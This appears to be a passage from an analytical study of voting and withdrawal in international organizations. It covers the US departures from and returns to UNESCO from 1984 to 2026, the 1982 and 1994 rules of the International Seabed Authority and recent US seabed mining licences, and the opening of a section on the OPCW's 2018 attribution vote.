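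Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary of state for international organizations, made a fuller case that month in a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz. The memorandum is in a declassified briefing file, *IPC Meeting on UNESCO, November 9, 1984, 2:00 P.M* (Hill 1984). Newell objected to UNESCO's work on disarmament, to its support for the Palestine Liberation Organization and southern African liberation movements, and to the idea of "collective rights", which he thought diminished the rights of individuals. He also feared a code of conduct for multinational companies. He called the new information order a real threat to press freedom and expected its supporters to make only occasional tactical retreats. Membership cost $50 million a year, and he could find no major benefit that the United States could not get another way.

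Newell also predicted that leaving UNESCO would have a "salutary effect" on other UN agencies and strengthen American influence in them. He expected withdrawal to do little harm to American foreign policy and to meet weak opposition at home. He advised against encouraging other countries to follow, though he thought some eventually would.

The timing of the notice followed from a clause that members had added to UNESCO's constitution in 1954, after the three Eastern European withdrawals. The clause, reproduced in the document collection *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, says that a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice. Because the United States gave notice three days before the end of 1983, it had to wait only about a year. Giving notice in the first week of January would have meant waiting nearly two.

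### How much the information order mattered

Americans had heard more about the new information order than about any other part of UNESCO's work, but by the end of 1983 it was probably no longer the decisive grievance.

Congress had already passed a law that would end American support if UNESCO took certain actions against the freedom of the press. In February 1983, ten months before the notice of withdrawal, the State Department reported to Congress that UNESCO had debated such policies but had not implemented any, so the law's condition had not been met.

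The General Conference of November 1983 also went fairly well for the West. Hill's file includes a defence of membership by three officers of the US National Commission for UNESCO, a body that Congress set up to link the agency with American organizations. They counted 49 resolutions on communication and considered 33 unobjectionable. The Soviet Union and East Germany withdrew the worst of the others before they reached the floor. The conference approved studies of government censorship and of the press as a watchdog, and agreed to treat the new order as "an evolving process" with no fixed set of rules. Edmund Hennelly, a Mobil Oil executive who led the American delegation, had gone to Paris expecting to support withdrawal, but he came back calling the conference one of the least politicized in recent memory.

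American press organizations, which had the most to lose from the information order, mostly wanted the United States to stay in UNESCO. The American Newspaper Publishers Association warned that leaving would almost certainly encourage governments that restricted the press. If the United States had to leave, the association wanted it to do so with its allies. Freedom House, which monitored press freedom, called for the United States to take a larger part in UNESCO. Dana Bullen of the World Press Freedom Committee said that the 1983 conference saw no assault on the media serious enough to justify withdrawal.

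Newell answered that the improvements were tactical exceptions to a settled pattern. He could point to ten years of hostile debates, and two calm years prove little about a majority's intentions. But UNESCO had never adopted the measures he most feared, and he did not explain why the United States could oppose them better without a vote.

The complaint about money was better supported. M'Bow first proposed a 9.7 percent programme increase for 1984 and 1985, while other UN agencies, according to Newell, kept to little or no growth. Members settled on a Nordic compromise. *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* (Tifft 1984), published in TIME magazine, reported that the United States was the only country to vote against both the original request and the compromise. UNESCO officials put the agreed real increase at 2.5 percent, and Newell put it at between 3.8 and 5.5 percent. After removing inflation and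 currency changes, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of Congress, calculated annual real growth of 7.9 percent for those two years, higher than even Newell's estimate (*UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices*, 1992). GAO's figures also show the budget shrinking by 1 percent a year in 1979–80 and growing by 1 percent a year in 1981–83, so the complaint fits the 1984–85 budget much better than the preceding five years.

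Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, complained that the countries with the votes did not pay the bill and the countries that paid it did not have the votes. GAO's figures for 1990 and 1991 support her complaint. By then 84 of UNESCO's 163 members, a majority, were paying the minimum rate of 0.015 percent each and together owed 1.2 percent of the dues.

"Politicization" is harder to measure. Staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that the programmes the State Department called politicized cost about $2 million a year out of $186 million, and considered them a very weak reason to leave. UNESCO's treatment of Israel was not a major motive either, at least in 1983. Newell told reporters that UNESCO had lately "behaved well" on the issue, and the Israeli government argued against the American withdrawal because it feared isolation.

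Thirteen federal agencies and 83 embassies and consulates responded to the administration's policy review, and according to a State Department official, none of the diplomatic posts recommended leaving. The National Science Foundation, reporting for seven scientific and technical agencies, concluded that the benefits clearly justified staying. The Department of Education thought that American delegates usually got their way on the issues that mattered most to them. Newell had these responses when he wrote his memorandum, in which he called the matter a foreign policy decision where technical benefits counted for less.

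The administration most likely wanted to discipline the UN agencies over their budgets and tone, and chose UNESCO because it had resisted most and the United States would lose little by leaving. The information order helped make the decision popular. The Heritage Foundation's *UNESCO*, a paper urging withdrawal, could cite the approval of the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and Walter Mondale, the leading Democrat of the day. M'Bow also made the decision easier. Western members described him as autocratic and combative, and both Tifft and TIME's *UNESCO Farewell* (1984) recount meetings in which he reportedly accused American officials of racism.

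### The talks of 1984 and the two departures

A year's notice gave both sides time to bargain, and President Reagan's national security adviser wrote that the President would reconsider if "concrete changes" appeared. But the day after the notice, Newell told reporters that there was "no conceivable way" UNESCO could change enough to keep the United States in, though he added that Washington might look again at the end of the year. M'Bow and the majority had little reason to make painful concessions if the Americans were going to leave anyway.

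The timing was also a problem. The General Conference, which meets every two years to set UNESCO's programme and budget, had just approved both. The United States had joined the consensus on the programme but voted against the budget. The conference was not due to meet again until late 1985, after the American notice expired. The officers of the National Commission pointed out that Washington could extend the notice by a year so that the conference could act, but Washington did not extend it.

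Other governments nevertheless pressed for reform. In May 1984 Britain put specific proposals before UNESCO's Executive Board, the smaller body that supervises the agency between conferences, and a group led by the Dutch representative drew up another set. Newell sent M'Bow a detailed list of American suggestions only on 13 July. Congress also asked its auditor, the GAO, for a review, which appeared in November as *Improvements Needed in UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices*. It found that member states barely supervised the staff and that M'Bow made most substantive decisions and many routine ones himself. The member states, including the United States, had allowed these faults to develop.

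Shultz confirmed the withdrawal on 20 December 1984. He wrote that that year's changes were not sufficient, but that enough reform later could bring the United States back. The United States would keep an observer mission in Paris and appoint a panel to watch UNESCO's progress. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman from Iowa, doubted that American views would be better protected "from an empty chair".

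Britain at first decided to stay and push for reform from within. When its National Commission for UNESCO met in December 1983, a clear majority of those who spoke favoured staying. But the British government gave notice in November 1984 and left at the end of 1985, as did Singapore. The other large contributors, including France, West Germany, Japan and Canada, remained, so the West never tested what would happen if most of UNESCO's funders left together.

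### What the departures cost UNESCO

UNESCO lost the American quarter of its dues at once and the British share, a little under 5 percent, a year later. GAO calculated that the regular budget, which dues pay for, fell in real terms by 14.3 percent a year in 1986–87, or about 27 percent over the two years. That is close to the share the two countries had paid, so the remaining members did not make up the loss.

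American officials had hoped to embarrass the Soviet Union in particular. Jean Gerard, the ambassador to UNESCO, said that since some of the agency's most objectionable programmes resembled Soviet policy, the Soviets could pay for them. The Soviet share of the budget rose from 12 percent when the United States left to 14.1 percent in 1990–91, but the budget was smaller by then. Japan became the largest contributor, with 16 percent.

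Tifft counted 3,380 UNESCO employees at the beginning of 1984, and GAO counted 2,697 regular staff in July 1991. If the two counts cover the same kinds of staff, the workforce shrank by about a fifth. The United States had also complained that too many staff worked at headquarters rather than in the countries UNESCO served. About 73 percent still worked at headquarters after the cuts, almost the same proportion as in 1984.

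The United States also gave up its vote and its right to sit on the Executive Board. It kept funding the parts of UNESCO it liked, contributing about $4 million in 1990–91, mainly for science. An outvoted power can therefore leave an agency and still choose which of its programmes to fund. Judging by GAO's figures, it can do so for a small fraction of its former dues.

### Whether leaving changed UNESCO

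The timing of UNESCO's reforms suggests that the departures did not force them. The budget fell immediately, but management hardly changed for three years. The panel that Shultz appointed concluded that no significant change would come under M'Bow. In November 1987 the General Conference elected Federico Mayor of Spain to replace him, and GAO told Congress in 1992 that comprehensive reform began only after 1988. UNESCO then cut the number of its separate activities from 2,041 in 1988–89 to 1,354 in 1990–91, began rating staff on their actual performance, and gave managers authority that M'Bow had kept for himself.

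In 1989 the General Conference also adopted a new communication strategy by consensus. It kept the old aim of a wider and better balanced flow of information but added that nothing should obstruct freedom of expression, and it promised developing countries practical help with their media. UNESCO stopped seeking formal principles for a new order, an effort that had worried Western governments after Belgrade. In 1991 it helped organize a meeting in Windhoek, Namibia, where African journalists issued a declaration calling for an independent press free of government control. UNESCO has promoted the declaration ever since.

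The change of leadership explains the timing of the management reforms better than the withdrawals do, though the withdrawals may have contributed to that change. M'Bow's second term was due to end in 1987 anyway, but he might have won a third if the agency had not lost its biggest contributor, and members who wanted the Americans back had an obvious reason to choose someone else. Stronger evidence suggests that the prospect of an American return influenced UNESCO. In 1991 it invited GAO, the American Congress's auditor, to inspect its management, which it would hardly have done if it had no interest in regaining the United States. GAO measured UNESCO's progress partly against the faults GAO had listed in 1984. A later GAO review, *UNESCO*, found that the agency had carried out or made progress on 8 of 12 recommendations.

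For communication policy, the end of the Cold War is the stronger explanation. The Soviet Union, which had sponsored the clause on state responsibility for the media, stopped jamming the BBC and the Voice of America in 1987, and by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening control of the Soviet press. The proposals Western governments most disliked had lost their most powerful backer. Developing countries also had less bargaining power than in the 1970s because many were deep in debt to Western banks.

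UNESCO would probably have changed its communication policy around 1989 even if the United States had stayed. Its texts had begun to move towards Western positions in 1982 and 1983, before anyone in Washington had publicly threatened to leave. The General Assembly, which the United States never left, offers a rough comparison. It had also endorsed the new order, but by 1990 its annual resolution on information only acknowledged that others had called for one, and members adopted that text without a vote. The American withdrawal probably did more to reform UNESCO's budgets and management, where the American demands were specific and GAO could check them.

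Earlier withdrawals from UNESCO give little evidence that leaving changes the agency. South Africa left in 1956 over UNESCO's publications on race, and the Executive Board answered that the agency had done nothing improper. South Africa returned only in 1994, after apartheid ended. Portugal gave notice in 1971 because of resolutions about its African colonies, and returned in September 1974, five months after a revolution in Lisbon brought in a government willing to give up the colonies. Indonesia gave notice in 1965 and cancelled it the next year, after General Suharto took over most of President Sukarno's power. In these cases, as in those of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, the country's own politics changed while UNESCO stayed much as it was.

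The United States has one better precedent, its withdrawal from the International Labour Organization in 1977 over complaints much like those it later made about UNESCO. President Carter brought the country back in 1980, citing improvements. Most of the organization's members had wanted it to return.

### The returns of 1997 and 2003

Britain and the United States did not return to UNESCO soon after 1989, which suggests that the information order was not the main obstacle. The State Department reviewed UNESCO in 1990, found the progress in management especially disappointing, and advised against rejoining. Britain rejoined in July 1997, two months after Labour defeated the Conservatives, whose government had withdrawn from UNESCO. The election explains that date better than UNESCO's reforms, which were several years old by then.

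President George W. Bush announced the American return on 12 September 2002, in the speech in which he asked the UN to act against Iraq. According to GAO's *Status of Reforms and Budgets* (2003), the administration said that UNESCO had made progress with its reforms. UNESCO had made progress, but his choice of that speech suggests that Bush also wanted to show goodwill towards the UN. The United States rejoined in October 2003, and its share of the budget was 22 percent, down from 25 percent when it left.

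| Period | American position in UNESCO | American share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1984 | Member under notice to leave | 25 percent of dues |
| 1985–2003 | Outside, with an observer mission | No dues, small voluntary payments |
| 2003–2011 | Member, paying | 22 percent of dues |
| 2011–2018 | Member, withholding | 22 percent of dues owed, none paid |
| 2019–2023 | Outside | No dues |
| 2023–2026 | Member, under notice from July 2025 | 22 percent of dues, about 8 percent of all funds |

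The 8 percent reported in Euronews' *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025) is the American share of everything UNESCO receives, including voluntary contributions, which have become a large part of the total. It is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier shares. By GAO's figures, dues supplied $445 million of UNESCO's $720 million in 1992–93, so a country paying a quarter of the dues would have supplied about 15 percent of all the money. Even allowing for this difference, UNESCO depends a good deal less on the United States than it did in 1983.

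### The Palestine vote and the second round

On 31 October 2011 the General Conference admitted Palestine as a full member by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. A state outside the UN needs two-thirds of the members present and voting to join UNESCO, which meant 81 of 121 votes. If 40 of the abstainers, who included Britain, had voted no, Palestine would not have been admitted.

President Obama had to stop American payments at once because two acts of Congress, passed in 1990 and 1994, forbade funding for any UN body that gave the Palestinians full membership before they had a recognized state. Everyone at the conference knew about these laws, so the majority knew roughly what its decision would cost and accepted the loss of more than a fifth of the agency's dues.

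UNESCO had to economize again. For 2014 and 2015 it worked to a spending plan of $507 million, although members had approved a budget of $653 million. The 22 percent gap equaled the American share. In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference because it had not paid for two years. It had also lost the leverage of a contributor, and its unpaid dues kept growing.

In July 2017 the World Heritage Committee, which decides UNESCO's list of protected sites, listed the Old City of Hebron as a Palestinian site in danger. TRT Español's *Con denuncias de “sesgo antiisraelí”, EE.UU. abandona la Unesco por tercera vez* links this listing to President Trump's decision to leave UNESCO. The United States gave notice in October, and its withdrawal took effect at the end of 2018. The administration complained of bias against Israel and a failure to reform, and also cited the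 growing American arrears, which resulted from US law.

President Biden's administration wanted to return because China had become UNESCO's largest contributor and was gaining influence there. In December 2022, Congress passed a waiver that let the government pay UNESCO despite the two older laws. Members voted 132 to 10 to readmit the United States in mid-2023, and it agreed to pay about $619 million in arrears for the seven years in which it had refused to pay. The refusal had gained it nothing, and Palestine, admitted in 2011, was still a member when the United States returned.

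On 22 July 2025 the second Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO again. TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history* quotes the State Department as calling Palestine's admission "highly problematic". The department also objected to UNESCO's promotion of "divisive social and cultural causes" and to its focus on the UN's development goals. Israel welcomed the announcement, although it had argued against the American withdrawal of 1984.

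### Why Palestine remained a member

A comparison with the 1970s helps explain why the American money had so little effect. In 1974 members excluded Israel from one of UNESCO's regional groups, and Congress responded by suspending American payments. Members let Israel into a group in 1976, and American funding resumed in 1977. Tifft credits the suspension with forcing the change. The majority could meet Congress's demand by reversing a single decision.

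In 2011 members had no comparable way to back down after admitting Palestine. UNESCO's constitution provides for expelling a member only if the UN has expelled it first, and Palestine was not a UN member. The General Conference could have amended the constitution, but that would have required a large majority to support removing a state they had just admitted. Membership continues without new funding or another vote, whereas an information programme needs both every two years, which gives opponents regular chances to weaken it.

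The American laws also made bargaining harder. The acts of 1990 and 1994 did not allow funds to be restored in return for a partial concession, so Obama's officials could not have traded the money for, say, an end to resolutions about Jerusalem. An automatic penalty is useful as a deterrent because nobody can doubt that it will follow, but once this one had failed to deter the vote, it was almost useless for getting the vote changed.

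The majority was also broader than the one that had pressed for the information order. France voted to admit Palestine, so the United States could not present the dispute as one between the West and everyone else. Members of the majority also cared a great deal about the result. Governments that might have dropped a phrase about balanced news in return for satellites and training were much less likely to give up the recognition of Palestine for money.

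Finally, members had learned to manage without the United States. China and voluntary donors supplied a larger share of UNESCO's income, and Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General in 2025, said the agency had expected the latest notice and prepared for it. The United States had not cancelled the notice by early October 2026, so its membership is due to end on 31 December 2026.

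## The deep seabed: majority rule rewritten to bring in the industrial powers, 1970–2026

UNESCO admitted Palestine and carried on without American money. The developing countries that set out in the 1970s to govern deep-seabed mining were in a weaker position, because only a few industrial states had companies able to reach the minerals. In 1982 they outvoted the United States and passed a treaty creating an international authority over the seabed, but most industrial states declined to ratify it. In 1994 the majority agreed to new voting rules that let a few industrial states block most decisions, and nearly all the industrial states then joined. The United States did not, and since 2025 it has been preparing to license mining on its own.

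The main resource is polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie on the seabed four to six kilometres down and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The best-known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, is in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, outside any country's waters.

### The Authority designed in 1982

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, that nobody should exploit the international seabed until states had agreed on a regime for it. The United States voted against the resolution and was not bound by it. A year later the Assembly declared the seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind" by 108 votes to none, with American support. Developing countries took the phrase to mean that everyone owned the minerals jointly and that an international body should control the mining and share out the proceeds. American governments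 never accepted that the phrase prevented their companies from mining before a treaty was in force.

A UN conference on the law of the sea opened in 1973 to settle this question along with fishing, navigation and territorial waters. The delegates agreed to vote only if they could not reach consensus. The Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus, had more than enough votes to win, and its influence extended even to the choice of the new authority's seat. According to a United Nations conference memorandum, the chairman of the seabed committee wrote Jamaica into the draft because of the Group's position.

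The main compromise came in 1976, when Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, offered the developing countries a "parallel system". A company that wanted to mine would submit an area large enough for two mines. The authority would give it one half and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the authority's own mining company. Kissinger also offered to help finance the Enterprise.

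The result was the International Seabed Authority. The United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority* sets out its organs. Every party to the convention is automatically a member. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, and decisions on matters of substance need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The Assembly elects a Council of 36 members, which runs the Authority. In the 1982 design, four Council seats went to large consumers or importers of the minerals, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining, four to countries that exported the same minerals from mines on land, and six to developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked ones. The other 18 seats were distributed by region.

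The Council needed a two-thirds or three-quarters majority, depending on the subject, and consensus for mining regulations and rules on sharing revenue. If all 36 members voted, ten could block a three-quarters decision. Western states could expect only about six of the eight consumer and investor seats, since the other two belonged to Eastern Europe. They would have needed votes from exporters or regional members to block a decision.

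Three features of the mining system in the United Nations' *Part XI The Area* mattered most to its critics. The first was a production limit to protect mines on land. It depended on nickel consumption. If N(t) is the trend value of world consumption in year *t*, and T is the first year of commercial seabed mining, the ceiling for year *t* was

[N(T − 1) − N(T − 6)] + 0.6 × [N(*t*) − N(T − 1)].

Seabed miners could supply an amount equal to the growth in demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If consumption rose by 20,000 tonnes a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be 100,000 + 12,000, or 112,000 tonnes. That would leave room for two full mines producing about 40,000 tonnes a year each, a common estimate at the time. The limit could last for 25 years, starting five years before mining began.

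Companies also had to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on request, at fair commercial prices, if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market. A review conference would meet 15 years after mining began. If the conference did not agree within five years, three-quarters of the members could amend the mining system, and the amendments would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them.

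### The vote of 30 April 1982

President Reagan ordered a review of the draft soon after taking office in 1981 and sent his delegation back the next year with demands for change. France's delegate opposed reopening provisions that states had agreed on through successive compromises, according to the United Nations' *170th Plenary meeting* (1982). A group of twelve states tried to mediate. Koh (2022), who presided over the conference as Singapore's ambassador, recalls that he asked the Americans to accept the group's proposals and would then have asked the developing countries to do the same, but the Americans refused.

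The United States then requested a vote, and the convention passed 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982) lists Israel, Turkey and Venezuela as the other opponents. Israel objected to the role of liberation movements, while Turkey and Venezuela objected mainly to the rules on maritime boundaries. The abstainers included Britain, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, and the Soviet Union and its allies. The Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), which is critical of the convention, acknowledges that France, Canada and Japan voted in favour.

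In a statement of 9 July (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan said that the states that had voted no or abstained produced more than 60 percent of the world's output and paid more than 60 percent of UN contributions. His figure includes the Soviet bloc, which had abstained partly because it thought the arrangements for early investors favoured American companies. The wealthy minority that withheld its support therefore did not agree on what the treaty should say.

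Reagan accepted most of the convention but objected to its seabed provisions. His first objection was that they would deter mining. Supporters of the limits on seabed production replied that cheap nickel, copper and cobalt from the sea could ruin exporters such as Zambia and Zaire, and that the ceiling let seabed miners supply much of the growth in demand. Reagan conceded that markets did not yet justify mining. But limiting output was a poor way to attract investors, and a compensation fund could have addressed the concern about exporters.

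He complained that the United States would not have a decision-making role that reflected its interests. The majority had already reserved a Council seat for the largest consumer, which everyone took to be the United States. That seat would have allowed it to block mining regulations, but on questions decided by vote it would have had one vote in 36.

Reagan also objected that amendments could bind the United States without its approval. Defenders of the review conference could answer that such amendments could come no sooner than 20 years after mining began, that three-quarters of the members would have to approve them twice, and that any state could withdraw with a year's notice. That was a weak answer for a company planning a mine that might run for decades, or for a government whose constitution requires the Senate's consent to treaties.

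The majority could defend the technology rules by citing the commercial price and the American offers of 1976. Reagan also worried that liberation movements might share in the revenue, but he had more protection than he acknowledged, because the Council had to agree by consensus on the rules for sharing it. His last objection was that qualified companies had no assured access to sites. However, once the Authority's technical commission recommended a mining plan, the Council could reject it only by consensus among the members other than the applicant's own government. The company still needed a production authorization, and the ceiling could prevent it from getting one.

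These points were arguable, and further bargaining might have settled them, but Reagan might not have signed even then. Koh remembers the American delegation saying after the vote that it would not have voted no if the text had included the group of twelve's proposals, although it had turned them down. Reagan's diary entry of 29 June 1982, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, records a decision not to sign even without the seabed provisions. In a letter kept by the Reagan Library, Doug Bandow, a former member of the American delegation, called the treaty an "avaricious grab" for the industrial countries' resources, money and technology.

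### Twelve years without the miners

The United States already had an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which let it license American companies to mine in international waters. Other industrial states passed similar laws. On 2 September 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany made an agreement to avoid conflicts between their companies' claims. According to United Nations records, a group of states at the conference condemned the agreement as a violation of the convention and said other countries were entitled not to recognize it.

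That threat mattered because a mine costs a great deal, and its owners need a legal title that banks and buyers will respect. The Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reported that the American stand had disturbed some mining companies too. Metal prices then stayed too low to make mining worthwhile, so no company tested whether banks and buyers would accept its American licence.

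Bernard Oxman's *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* recounts that most other industrial states signed the convention but did not ratify it. In July 1994 the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) counted 61 ratifications, all but one from developing countries, which was enough to bring the convention into force that November. The majority would then have had an Authority with no mining companies and few members able to pay for it, and the industrial states would have faced a treaty they had not shaped to their liking.

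Satya Nandan, a Fijian diplomat in charge of the subject at the UN, worked to reopen the seabed chapter, and states held informal consultations from 1990 to 1994. By then many developing countries had themselves turned towards markets. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

The agreement changes the convention without being called an amendment. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) provides that it prevails wherever the two texts conflict, and that any state ratifying the convention later accepts both. Earlier parties that signed under a simplified procedure became bound after a year unless they objected. The majority could not put the agreement into effect alone, because it needed 40 states to enter into force, including seven investors in seabed mining, five of which had to be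 developed countries.

### The new voting rules

Consensus is now the general rule throughout the Authority. The Council and Assembly may vote only after exhausting all efforts to reach consensus, and the Council can postpone a vote to allow more talks. The Assembly has also lost much of its freedom to act, because it must base its decisions on Council recommendations for any subject within the Council's competence and for any administrative or financial matter. If the Assembly rejects a recommendation, it can only send it back to the Council.

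If the Council does vote, its members are divided into four chambers. Consumers, investors and land-based exporters each have a chamber of four members, and the developing countries holding special-interest or regional seats form the fourth chamber. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. This goes further than an ordinary double majority because the second count is taken separately in each chamber.

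Suppose the Council votes on closing part of the seabed to mining because of evidence of serious environmental harm. Of its 36 members, 33 vote in favour and 3 against. The proposal has more than the 24 votes it needs, but it fails because the three opponents hold three of the four investor seats, so a majority of that chamber opposed it. If only two investors had voted against it, it would have passed by 34 to 2. Three countries in the same small chamber can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 members support.

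An application to mine is even easier to protect. If the technical commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore save the plan by voting for it. If the Council does not act within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. The 1982 rule, which required consensus for rejection, gave recommended plans stronger protection on paper, but the new agreement removed the production limit that could have kept an approved miner from starting.

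One consumer seat on the Council is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, if that state wants it. That state is the United States, and this won't change even if China's economy becomes larger. Ken Adelman, who had lobbied allies against the treaty for Reagan, wrote that the permanent seat gives the United States "veto power", according to UNCLOS Debate's *Key Reagan opponent of UNCLOS now concedes*. He is right about the subjects that still require consensus in the Council: mining regulations, revenue sharing and amendments to the seabed chapter. On other subjects, the United States would need two more consumers to block a decision.

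Control over money is stricter. Decisions with financial implications must be based on the recommendations of a 15-member Finance Committee, which decides substantive matters by consensus. The five largest contributors to the Authority's budget have guaranteed seats, so each can block a recommendation alone. The UN General Assembly accepted a similar committee in 1986 to keep American funding, but the Authority's rule is part of a treaty. The five lose their guaranteed seats once the Authority can cover its expenses from mining instead of members' dues.

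The majority also gave up most of the substance that Reagan had objected to.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Mining technology | Companies must sell to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise buys on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Money for the Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Members owe it nothing |
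| Changing the mining system | Review conference can bind all members | Amendments first need consensus in the Council |

Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the Authority's control over sites, the reserved areas and a claim on future revenue. They also gained a fund, paid for mostly by mining companies, for countries whose exports suffer from seabed mining. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, judged the changes necessary for wider acceptance of the regime and asked whether other economic organizations should follow the model. Some recent designs for an AI compute body resemble it.

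### What the concessions bought

Germany joined the convention in 1994; France, Japan and China in 1996; Russia and Britain in 1997; the European Community in 1998; and Canada in 2003. The convention now has 172 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. Few of the large industrial states would have joined on the 1982 terms, so the bargain succeeded in bringing them in. The alliance of states licensing seabed mining under their own laws lost every important member except the United States.

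The Authority has since issued about thirty exploration contracts, but no company has mined commercially under it, so developing countries have received no mining revenue. Its members have not finished the mining regulations, partly because these still require consensus in the Council. The veto that reassured industrial states in 1994 also lets any Council member hold up the rules.

The negotiators had foreseen that opponents might delay mining by never completing the rules. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to mine can give the Council two years to finish them, after which the Council must consider an application even if the rules are incomplete. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used this clause in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in 2023 without regulations. Meanwhile, opinion among the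 industrial states had shifted. France and Germany, both large investors in exploration, now support a ban or a pause. HeadTopics' *Trump Admin Awards First Deep-Sea Mining Leases Amid Legal Challenges* puts the total number of countries that do at more than 45. Protections written for mining investors can also serve governments that want no mining.

### Why the United States stayed out

President Clinton's government signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention. The United States was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998, when the time limit for such membership ran out. Ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators said they would oppose it, the minimum needed to block it if all 100 voted.

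Supporters of joining argue that the agreement gave Reagan what he asked for. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* collects statements to this effect, including one that the United States could block most of the Authority's substantive decisions. Supporters have the stronger argument on the seabed rules, since the changes address nearly every item in Reagan's July statement. Many opponents would object under any voting rule, even one that gives Washington a veto, because they do not think an international body should have authority over American companies on the high seas or receive royalties from them.

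The majority cannot easily take back its concessions, because changing the voting rules would require consensus in the Council, and the states that joined after 1994 have no reason to give up their protection. China has sat in the consumers' chamber, where the seat reserved for the United States remains unclaimed.

### American licences outside the Authority, 2025–2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources*, to speed up seabed mining, including permits under the 1980 act. The Metals Company applied for one within days. According to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), the company used American law to bypass the stalled negotiations at the Authority, and the US government treats mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. James (2026), in *A Vancouver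 Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, describes the American route as a way for companies to bypass UN protections.

The legal dispute is over whether the common heritage principle binds a state that never joined the convention. The United States can argue that treaties bind only their parties and that it objected to this one from the start. Its critics reply that the principle has become general international law and that the United States voted for the declaration of 1970. The Authority's members cannot easily get a ruling, because the United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of the convention's courts.

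The application first covered about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone and now covers about 65,000, roughly the area of Sri Lanka, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The company has also applied to explore a second tract almost twice that size. In June 2026 another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., announced that its application had passed an early regulatory check, as Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*.

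Opposition has moved to American courts. On 30 September two conservation groups sued the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, for certifying an exploration application from The Metals Company. They accuse the agency of withholding documents that the 1980 act requires it to make public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

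By late November 2026 NOAA had not issued a permit for commercial mining in international waters. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December. But at a conference in Japan, a NOAA official promised the first certification of a commercial application within two months and the first permit within twelve (Van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*). The December decision may therefore be only a step towards a permit. The seabed leases that the US government auctioned on 19 November are separate, because they lie in federal waters off American Samoa (Van Dyke, *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry*, 2026), where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

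If The Metals Company gets its permit, the Authority's members will have no practical way short of force to stop its ships, but they will have leverage over the metal. Article 137 of the convention forbids them to recognize rights to minerals that anyone takes outside the Authority's rules. The company has relied on a Swiss-based shipping contractor and a Japanese smelter, and Switzerland and Japan are both parties to the convention, so the company's business may depend on how strictly they apply that article.

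## The 2018 vote that let the OPCW name perpetrators

In 1994 the members of the Seabed Authority gave a few industrial states the power to block most of its decisions. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, as *Strengthening Global Regimes* (Anthony, 2020) points out, gives no state or group of states a special status. OPCW members have equal votes, and in June 2018 Britain, France and the United States used them to defeat Russia. Members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the task of attribution, which means officially identifying who carried out a chemical attack, as distinct from establishing whether one took place.

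### Why nobody could name the attacker

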